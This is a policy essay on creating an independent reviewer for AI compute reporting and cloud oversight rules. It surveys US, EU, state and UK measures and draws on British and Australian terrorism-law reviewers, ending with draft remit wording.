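# Designing an independent reviewer for AI compute reporting and cloud oversight rules

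## Compute reporting and cloud rules in force and proposed

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Since 2023, governments have tried to use it to oversee AI. Some have told developers to report very large training runs, or data centre owners to report very large clusters of chips. Some have proposed that companies renting out computing power should check who their customers are. Much of the information collected under these rules is commercially secret, and some of it concerns national security. The rules also change every few months, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether they work.

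Security law has long had the same problem, and the United Kingdom and Australia each address it with an independent reviewer. This is a person outside the government's chain of command who examines how a law works, sees the secret material behind it and publishes conclusions. No government seems to have created such an office for AI compute rules, and nobody seems to have published a blueprint for one. A design has to start with what the rules require, whom they apply to and which of them are in force, which is fewer than one might expect.

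### Why governments count chips

In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, until the output improves. Engineers measure the total arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with a fractional part. American law repeatedly uses the figure of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a single chip would need around eight thousand years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. To finish in a hundred days, a developer needs about 29,000 chips in a cluster, a set of machines with links fast enough to work on one job. The chips alone cost more than half a billion dollars, and the building draws as much electricity as a small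 town.

The main argument for regulating AI through compute is that large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues make this argument at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy in seconds, chips are physical, so a government can detect them, count them and keep them from particular buyers. Only a handful of companies can make the advanced ones.

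A compute threshold attaches a legal duty to anything above a set amount of compute. It is convenient because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Its weakness is that compute is only a proxy for the model's capabilities, which are what regulators care about. Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year, even as larger runs bring more developers above it. Most defenders of thresholds accept this and treat the number as a first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely.

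A developer can report to a government directly by adding up the operations it expects to use, filing a report with an agency and answering the agency's questions. But many developers rent chips by the hour from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The provider then has records of who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, though it usually doesn't know what the customer is computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving providers formal duties, including record keeping, modelled on the know-your-customer checks that require banks to verify who a client is and who owns it. A cloud provider would check a customer's identity when the account opens, keep the records, monitor for use above a set level, and report to the government when a customer exceeds it.

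### The American reporting rules that never arrived

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first attempt at a general reporting duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. A company training a model using more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who acquired a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to compel reports from developers.

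On 29 January 2024, Commerce proposed regulations to implement the order. They would require American providers of rented computing and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. Providers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, identify the account's ultimate owner, and certify to Commerce every year that they were doing so. They would also have to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer training a large model that could help in malicious cyber activity, though the draft set no numerical threshold for "large".

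The companion proposal of 11 September 2024 came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. A company would have to report every quarter if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The same requirement would apply to a company acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the 2023 order. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that the rule would affect no more than 15 companies.

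Commerce had not finalised either proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and it appears not to have finalised either since. The revocation removed the order that had called for quarterly reports, but the customer checks were also based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which he did not revoke. An administration that wanted the checks could therefore resume work on the draft.

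A third instrument, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, did become law on paper. Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it was published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It added controls on the weights of certain advanced models and set up a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and set quotas for many in the middle tier. The quotas were measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives the standard national quota as 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

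In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and someone who read only the published regulations in that time would have had a poor idea of the law officials were applying. Companies could not be sure which older export rules had survived alongside the framework, and the bureau had to issue guidance on 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the guidance confirmed that a licence requirement from November 2023 still applied to advanced chips sent to any company headquartered in China, even if the company would receive them elsewhere.

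### What replaced them in 2026

The rules that followed mostly require information as a condition of permission to export chips. An early one was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, which changed how officials judge applications to export certain chips to China. Applicants must list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The company receiving the chips must run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from logging in, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The customer checks are much like those in the 2024 proposal, but they apply only to those who want a licence.

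An executive order of June 2026 instead provides for voluntary government access to new models before release, and for a classified benchmark for what it calls "covered frontier models". A benchmark measures what a model can do, so it avoids the weakness of counting operations. But outsiders cannot check a classified benchmark, and developers do not have to take part.

The most important American rule now in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent time in a third country on restricted chips they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, which the bureau reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover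 providing computing power through the cloud.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered and covers data centres "wherever located". This is much wider than the description in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), which says the restrictions cover data centres inside the embargoed countries.

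If a data centre bought its chips for other purposes and later starts serving such customers at volume, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then get a licence. Data centres already doing so before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products and posts to show people on online shops and social media.

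Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, says "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP at one data centre or across "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. At the TPP per chip implied by the old national quotas, the threshold is about 760 H100-class chips. Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the TPP per chip, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

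This threshold is low compared with the earlier ones, but the different units obscure that. The 10^26 figure is a total number of operations, while TPP and the old cluster threshold measure speed. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the 10^20 in the September 2024 proposal. Chips exactly at the threshold, running at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The new rule therefore applies to amounts of computing power far too small to train a frontier model in any reasonable time. That may be deliberate, since the rule's stated concerns include running advanced models as well as training them.

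How sites are linked also matters. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites work out whether the rule would count them together, and consider separating the computing that serves Chinese and other D:5 customers from the rest. Some operators will presumably rearrange their networks to keep each site under the threshold. That would be lawful, but anyone judging whether the rule works would need to take it into account.

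A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement if reports are filed. The reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), and the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file them, according to Morrison Foerster.

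Those monthly reports appear to be the only data the government routinely receives under the rule. Otherwise, the rule relies on due diligence by data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories, which must investigate their customers, including direct and indirect ownership by anyone in the listed countries. The bureau receives these files when somebody applies for a licence or an investigator asks for them. Customers below the threshold may not appear in government records. A reviewer who saw only the bureau's files would miss companies that decided they did not need a licence.

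The rule was also made in an unusual way. It is an interim final rule, so it bound companies before anyone outside government had commented; comments are open until 19 January 2027. Johnson notes that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior notice, and that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. A press release from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote the rule and directed the work. (A recent executive order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence.") "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. If the press release is right, the agency that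 administers the rule probably does not hold the papers explaining why the threshold is 12,000,000.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule makes a "contestable" claim about whether earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, whose replacement had been pending since May 2025.

### Europe, the American states and Britain

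The European Union requires AI providers to notify a public authority when a training run exceeds a set size, a requirement the United States has dropped. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the former American threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides. Providers must also record the compute they used in technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers. The Commission can change the threshold on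 its own, through a delegated act, if advances in technology make 10^25 a poor guide to risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers developers who have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Those who also have annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But no developer has to send the state its compute figure. Each developer calculates its own total and decides whether the law applies to it, so a reviewer would have no compute filing to inspect.

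New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law close to California's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", a July 2026 note by Morrison Foerster, identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California uses the term "large frontier developer" too, and its definition relies on a count of operations. Illinois probably uses a similar count, though the shared term does not prove it.

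Britain has the best-known independent reviewer of security law, but it has no equivalent statute and currently has almost no compute law to review. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but no duty to report training runs has followed. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models before release with the developers' consent. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, comes closest to a count of computing capacity. It places security duties on data centres according to their electrical load, from one megawatt in most cases, but these duties concern keeping the centres running rather than what their customers train.

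The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Trigger | Data supplied | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Training run above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data); clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Training plans, security of weights, safety tests; cluster location and power | Commerce Department |
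| US customer identification proposal, January 2024 | No final rule appears to have followed | Foreign customer opens a cloud account, or trains a large model with potential for cyber misuse | Identity, ownership and payment details; reports of large training runs | Cloud provider keeps the records; Commerce Department receives certifications and reports |
| US quarterly reporting proposal, September 2024 | No final rule appears to have followed | Training run above 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 operations per second with links above 300 Gbit/s | Quarterly notice, then answers to questions | Bureau of Industry and Security |
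| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 | Chip exports worldwide, with national quotas of 790,000,000 TPP | Licence applications | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| US chip licence policy, January 2026 | Final rule | Application to export certain chips to China | List of remote users with ties to named countries; details of customer checks | Bureau of Industry and Security and reviewing agencies |
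| US executive order, June 2026 | In force, voluntary | "Covered frontier models" | Access to models before release | Federal government |
| US remote access rule, November 2026: data centres | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open to 19 January 2027 | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau | Licence application, resting on the company's own customer checks | Bureau of Industry and Security |
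| US remote access rule, November 2026: five countries | As above | Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence application, or monthly reports where the American-company exemption applies | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Applies since 2 August 2025 | Training above 10^25 operations | Notification within two weeks, with supporting information | European Commission |
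| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework and incident reports, but no compute figure | The public; Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and incident reports | The public; state authorities |
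| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits | Not established here |
| United Kingdom | No statutory duty | None | Model access by agreement | AI Security Institute |

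## What an independent reviewer of legislation is

*Independent Review of Terrorism Laws*, a 2014 paper by David Anderson, then the British reviewer of terrorism law, describes the office of independent reviewer as a combination of three features. The government chooses someone independent of it, gives that person unrestricted access to classified documents and the people who work with them, and promptly publishes the person's conclusions, whether it likes them or not. None of these features is unusual alone, but Anderson knew of only two governments that combined them, Britain's and Australia's.

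The combination matters because ministers can usually answer critics with some version of "If you had seen what I have seen", but that reply doesn't work on a critic who has read the same files. The combination also makes the reviewer's approval credible.

An argument over secret evidence in 2011 and 2012 shows what independence and access each contribute. The British government wanted to let judges in more civil cases consider security evidence that the other side could not see. It claimed publicly that some cases could not be tried fairly otherwise, and that American agencies had become nervous about sharing intelligence that British courts might disclose. Ministers had full access to the evidence for both claims, but they wanted the bill to pass. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights could not check the claims, so it asked Anderson.

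At first officials gave Anderson only briefings. He was independent and could speak publicly, but he had not seen enough to judge whether the security agencies were being overcautious or the government lacked the evidence, and he told the committee so. Officials then let him read all the secret material in seven cases and question the lawyers working on them. He concluded, cautiously, that in a small number of cases it was better to have the secret procedure available. On the American claim, the committee described itself as "wholly dependent" on him. He also thought the bill gave ministers too much control over when to use the procedure, and Parliament amended it to leave that decision to judges.

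The Australian reviewer delivered a report in December 2012, but the government did not release it until budget day in May 2013. Australia has since set a 30-day limit for publishing most such reports. Britain has no fixed limit, and its Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's report on terrorism law in 2024 came out on 29 May 2026.

### How the British and Australian offices arose

On 21 November 1974, bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which banned the IRA, widened police powers of arrest and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The powers lapsed unless both Houses renewed them, at first every six months and later every year. By 1977 the Home Secretary wanted an independent source of information to reassure people worried about civil liberties.

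That December the government asked Lord Shackleton, a former Labour minister, to assess how effective the law was and how it affected liberty. It told him to take "the continuing need" for such a law as given. He reported in August 1978, and the government accepted several of his recommendations, including regular statistics on the use of the powers and a seven-day limit on detention at ports. It rejected his proposal to let the offence of withholding information about terrorism lapse in Great Britain.

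Review became annual in 1984. According to researchers at the University of Birmingham, Lord Elton, a Home Office minister, offered an annual review to prevent an amendment that would have added a commission of inquiry to the legislation. He told the House of Lords that the reviewer would see sensitive papers and would be "a person whose reputation would lend authority to his conclusions", since part of the evidence would stay secret. The post had no basis in statute for about the next twenty years. Jonathan Hall, who held it from 2019 to 2026, dates the first statutory appointment to 2005 in the barristers' magazine Counsel.

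The Terrorism Act 2000 made the main powers permanent, which ended the annual vote on them and strengthened the case for regular review. The Home Secretary must now appoint someone to report on that Act every year, and since 2015 the reviewer has also been free to choose which other terrorism statutes to examine.

The *National Security Act 2023*, which covers espionage, sabotage and other threats from foreign states, created a parallel reviewer post. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website*, Hall also took on that post in February 2024 and published his first annual report in the role in December 2025. Rupert Jones, a former judge, succeeded him in both posts on 23 November 2026. The Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026) describes the reviewer's task as assessing whether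 the laws are fair, effective and proportionate.

Just Security's *UK Government Proposes Creation of its own Privacy and Civil Liberties* describes a plan the government announced in 2014 to replace the office with a board modelled on an American one. Britain still has a single reviewer.

Australia passed its first counter-terrorism laws in 2002 and took most of the decade to agree on who should review them. Mark Dreyfus, an MP who later became attorney-general, noted in a speech on the eventual bill that a committee had unanimously asked for an independent reviewer in 2006. A Senate committee found an earlier draft too vague and recommended in 2008 that the bill describe the role fully, list the criteria for judging a law and appoint a panel of three.

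The *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* (Federal Register of Legislation) created one Monitor instead of three. It has separate sections on the Monitor's functions, appointment, staff, reports and immunity from lawsuits, and it includes powers to compel evidence. According to Dreyfus (2013), the Monitor asks whether a law remains necessary, effective, proportionate and consistent with Australia's human rights obligations. An amending Act, the *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* (Parliament of Australia), added that nobody may direct the Monitor in doing the job.

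Hall sums up the British version as "No powers, no staff or premises", and he prefers it that way. He argues that express powers need limits, which governments may be tempted to draw tightly, and that officials may refuse to hand over anything the statute doesn't require them to. He relies instead on the outcry that would follow if ministers cut the reviewer off. That is plausible for an office with more than forty years of custom behind it, but few people would notice if officials withheld papers from a compute reviewer in its first year. A new office probably needs more of its terms in writing, as Australia's did.

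### How a reviewer differs from other watchdogs

Suppose a government requires cloud providers to report customers who may be training large AI models. The agency in charge then issues guidance that treats anyone who rents more than a thousand AI chips for a week as such a customer. One provider reports 300 customers. Nearly all of them are forecasting the weather, rendering films or screening drug molecules, and the agency now holds their names, payment details and usage records without needing them.

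The agency is the regulator in this example: it applies the rule to particular companies. It could solve the problem fastest, by withdrawing the guidance and deleting the records. But it wrote the guidance, and it may well take 300 reports as a sign that the rule is working.

A company auditor would be little help, because auditors check whether a company meets its obligations. This one would compare the provider's reports with the guidance and find them complete. Illinois will require audits of this kind from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an annual audit in which an outside auditor with technical expertise in AI safety checks whether a large developer has complied with the Act and has the internal controls to keep complying.

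The developer hires and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note on the bill. The auditor gets unredacted versions of documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The public gets a "high-level summary", which the developer must post within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An Illinois auditor may therefore learn more about one developer than a reviewer of legislation would, but the auditor's job does not include judging whether the Act is a good one.

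An inspector general examines the conduct of officials. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can inquire into whether an intelligence agency has obeyed the law, followed its minister's directions and behaved properly. An inquiry can begin with a complaint or on the Inspector-General's own initiative. If the compute agency had such an inspector general, the provider could complain, and the inspector general might find that the guidance went further than the statute allowed. If the statute did allow the guidance, the inspector general would have much less to criticise, even if the result was foolish.

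A court could strike down the guidance whether or not the agency agreed, and might order the agency to destroy the records, but somebody would have to sue first. The customers may not know that the provider reported them, and the provider may hesitate to sue an agency whose licences it needs. Anderson points out that judges also work from the cases that happen to reach them and the facts the parties choose to put in evidence, so a ruling for one provider would reveal little about what the others were sending the agency.

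Some statutes order a one-off evaluation. The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014, for example, required a review of the state's investigatory powers by May 2015, which Anderson carried out. In the cloud case, an evaluator would find the 300 reports only if the evaluation came after the guidance. After that evaluation, nobody would be responsible for checking whether the agency had fixed the problem or for reading the next version of the guidance.

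An independent reviewer could not overturn the guidance or compensate anyone. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation tells the public that he "cannot investigate or provide redress in respect of particular incidents". Reviewers do sometimes study a single event, as Hall did after police stopped the French publisher Ernest Moret in 2023, but they do so to learn about the power officials used.

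In the cloud case, the reviewer would read the reports from every provider, work out what share concerned ordinary customers, ask officials what they had done with the information, and publish the findings. If 95% of the reports were useless, the reviewer could recommend a narrower definition and check the following year whether the agency had adopted it.

### The argument for a reviewer of compute rules

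Anderson closed his paper by raising the possibility that other areas of law might benefit from the same scrutiny. He was not writing about AI, but his reasons for having a terrorism reviewer convert fairly easily into an argument for a compute reviewer:

1. The public cannot see the facts it would need to judge the rules.
2. The government can widen its powers under them.
3. Legislators cannot test what officials tell them.
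4. A trusted person with access to the secret material can.

If all four hold, a legislature that appoints a reviewer will learn things it could not otherwise find out. But this argument relies on an analogy with terrorism law, and compute rules differ from it in important ways. Many of the secrets belong to companies, which also bear most of the burden, and the facts are technical.

Some facts about AI compute are secret, and some are unknown even to governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or detect undisclosed training runs.

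A terrorism reviewer can usually learn from the government's files why officials used a power. A reviewer of compute rules would learn much less from the files at the Bureau of Industry and Security, because companies keep most of the records of their customer checks. Secrecy is a good reason to have a reviewer, but government files, which existing reviewers mainly rely on, would contain only part of the secret information.

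British terrorism powers widened for a long time, as governments kept renewing a temporary law, extended it to international terrorism and eventually made its successor permanent. After 2010 a new government narrowed them. It cut the maximum detention before charge from 28 days to 14 and repealed a search power that police had used more than 250,000 times in a single year.

Compute rules have also moved in both directions, and much faster. The United States abandoned its general reporting duty within fifteen months, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended controls on shipping chips to cover remote access. Without a new statute, the Commerce Secretary can now add countries to the licensing list and the European Commission can change its 10^25 threshold. A more accurate premise would be that officials can change their powers quickly and legislators may not notice.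 That still supports having a reviewer.

Individuals have less at stake under compute rules than under terrorism law, though. When Anderson wrote, police could hold a traveller at a British port for up to nine hours without any suspicion. A company under a compute rule has to fill in forms or, at worst, loses a sale. It also has lawyers and a trade association, and can complain on its own. If independent review exists to protect people who cannot protect themselves, the case for a compute reviewer is weaker.

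The objection is not fatal, partly because existing reviewers already look at laws that burden technology companies. INSLM's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2020) records a public hearing the Australian Monitor held on a law that lets agencies require communications companies to help investigate suspects who use encryption. In Britain, Hall warned that the state-threats legislation is broad enough to catch developers of encrypted messaging apps, according to TechRadar's *Creating apps like Signal or WhatsApp could be 'hostile activity'*.

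More importantly, companies only complain about rules that are too strict. If a threshold is so high, or so easy to avoid, that a rule catches nobody, no company has a reason to mention it. The people exposed to the danger the rule was supposed to reduce lose out, and they have no way of knowing. Lord Shackleton had to assess effectiveness as well as liberty in 1977, so looking for weak rules is an old part of the job. Hall recommended a new power to act against state-linked organisations, roughly as Britain bans terrorist groups, and the government introduced it. A compute reviewer might spend as much time on rules that are too weak as on rules that are too strict.

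Legislators could not test official claims for themselves in the secret evidence debate, but some have more access than others. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sees classified material, although its remit is limited to the intelligence agencies and, as Hall notes, it has complained about their cooperation. In the United States, some members of Congress see intelligence, and committees can subpoena companies. The harder problem for them may be the technical content. If officials claimed that rented computing becomes dangerous at 12,000,000 TPP, a senator could read all the classified material behind that claim and still be unable to judge whether the number is right.

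The same might be true of the reviewer, so the claim that a trusted person can test official statements is the weakest part of the argument. Anderson could read seven case files and reach a view because assessing evidence is part of a barrister's job. All five people who have held the British post since 2001 have had that training, but it would not help them work out whether a cluster had performed 10^26 operations. The claim holds for compute rules only if the reviewer has technical staff or can borrow them from a sufficiently independent organisation.

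### Whether audits, courts and expiry dates are enough

A sceptic could argue that other checks already do the reviewer's job. Auditors examine the companies, courts restrain the agency, and an expiry date forces the legislature to reconsider the law. The United States also has the Paperwork Reduction Act. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the White House budget office must approve an agency's plan to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency must describe the information it wants, explain why it needs it and estimate the time and cost of answering.

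Expiry dates have the least encouraging history of these checks. The British renewal debates on terrorism powers never led to repeal, and Lord Carlile, the reviewer from 2001 to 2011, called them "a bit of a fiction". The government introduced annual review in 1984 partly to give those debates some substance. An expiry date may work better with a reviewer, because legislators can then read the reviewer's report before they vote.

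Courts are more powerful than independent reviewers, but they don't design the replacement for a law they rule against. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declared the indefinite detention of certain foreign terrorism suspects incompatible with human rights. The government replaced it with control orders, which imposed different but still severe restrictions and could also continue indefinitely. American export rules are particularly hard to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the usual statutory provisions on judicial review. A company would mostly have to argue that a rule is unconstitutional or beyond the agency's powers.

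Paperwork approval is limited in a different way, because it relies on the agency's own estimates and comes before anyone has answered the form's questions. In the cloud case, the budget office could have approved the form without learning that nearly all those listed on it would be weather forecasters or film studios.

The sceptic's argument is stronger for rules that cover few companies or don't last. The September 2024 reporting proposal would have affected at most 15 companies, and a legislative committee could question all of them in a week or two. Nobody enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so a reviewer would have had almost nothing to observe. A permanent office is easier to justify when a rule covers many companies and gives officials a lot of discretion that outsiders cannot see. The November 2026 remote access rule does both, so it would help justify a permanent office if it lasts longer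 than its predecessors.

### Existing proposals

There seems to be no published proposal for an independent reviewer of compute rules, although a short search could easily miss one. The closest proposals concern either AI itself or terrorism law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty with a "Coalition Technical Body" that would review declared training runs. The body could require tests of the resulting models and publish details if its director-general thought this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. It would review AI models, but no outsider would be responsible for reviewing the treaty's rules.

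In June 2026 the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission told a parliamentary committee that a planned AI law risked creating an oversight framework without enough independence, according to Irish Legal News' *Concerns raised over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI law*. It was concerned about the bodies that would oversee AI under the law. John Ip, a counter-terrorism scholar at the University of Auckland, suggested to the public broadcaster RNZ (2021) that New Zealand copy the British reviewer, but for its terrorism legislation rather than AI.

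Australia may have come closest to having a reviewer for AI compute rules, without intending to. Since 5 December 2025, the Monitor's remit has covered any federal law to the extent that it relates to national security. If Australia adopted a compute reporting law on national security grounds, the Monitor could probably review it without further legislation.

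## The reviewer's remit and how often it reports

Australia's wording defines which laws the Monitor may examine, but a statute also has to set the questions a reviewer should answer about them. These could be whether people obey the rule, whether it works, whether the government still needs it, and whether officials have kept to its purpose.

Companies can comply fully with a rule that achieves little. For example, every data centre that serves Chinese customers above the November 2026 threshold might apply for a licence, while the customers spread their work over unconnected sites that each stay below 12,000,000 TPP. The rule might also work well for three years and then no longer serve its purpose because Chinese factories can make equally good chips.

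In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that a chip they are making is not a restricted data-centre chip. That control may be sensible, but it has little to do with remote access, and a reviewer would want to know why the rule includes it.

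British reviewers have worked with different combinations of these questions. The government told Lord Shackleton to assume that the law was needed. According to Anderson, John Rowe, the reviewer from 1993 to 2000, expected reports on the Terrorism Act 2000 to cover both how the Act had worked and whether it was still needed. The UK Parliament's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014* set the broadest terms. It required the reviewer to consider whether existing law was effective and proportionate, as well as future threats, privacy safeguards, changing technologies and the case for new legislation.

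Whether a rule is still needed is partly a political judgement. In 2016 the government gave Anderson three months to examine the intelligence agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. He agreed to decide whether the powers were useful and whether other methods could have produced the same results. But in *Shades of Independent Review*, Anderson (2017) recalls that he would have resisted ruling on whether they were proportionate, which he thought was Parliament's job. A compute reviewer could similarly assess whether the facts behind a threshold still hold and leave legislators to decide whether the rule's benefit justifies the cost to cloud companies.

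### Wording that reaches beyond statutes

The UK Parliament's *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015* makes the reviewer responsible for "reviewing the operation of" a list of provisions. A list can leave out relevant laws. Researchers at the University of Birmingham point out that before 2015 the reviewer could examine only laws containing a clause that required review, so the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 went unreviewed for years. Anderson asked for the remit to be defined by a general formula borrowed from Australia, partly so that it would cover immigration powers. The government refused, warning of uncertain boundaries and "an unhelpful precedent".

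The listed laws leave out some of what matters most. In Anderson's last years in the post, Parliament and Muslim communities raised far more concerns with him about the government's plans against extremism and Prevent, its programme to stop people being drawn into terrorism, than about the harsher terrorism powers. Prevent was outside his remit, so although he gave evidence about it and the Home Office cautiously briefed him, he could not give it the review he thought it needed.

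This weakness would appear much more often in American compute policy. For almost eighteen years, the most important document in cloud oversight was a 2009 advisory opinion that export rules did not cover rented computing. A reviewer assigned to examine how the export statute operated might never have read that opinion.

Enforcement policy can be just as important as the text of the regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the November 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips to another section of the regulations. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the rule, companies were unsure whether the requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) settled the point, and added that, "until further notice", legitimate data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.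 A reviewer could not have learned any of this from the regulations themselves.

A remit could cover all these instruments with wording along these lines:

> (1) The reviewer may examine any measure by which the government requires, requests or restricts:
> (a) reports about AI training runs or computing clusters;
> (b) checks on people who rent computing power, or records about them; or
> (c) the supply of AI chips or of remote access to them.
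>
> (2) "Measure" includes a regulation, executive order, licence condition, advisory opinion, guidance document, enforcement policy, voluntary agreement or published proposal, and any statute to the extent that it serves one of those ends. Measures other than proposals count whether or not the government has published them.
>
> (3) A decision to suspend, withdraw or stop enforcing a measure is also a measure. The reviewer may examine a measure for three years after it ends.
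>
> (4) The reviewer considers whether people comply with the measure, whether it achieves its stated purpose, whether the government still needs it, and whether officials have kept to that purpose.
>
> (5) The reviewer has complete discretion over which measures to examine and when.

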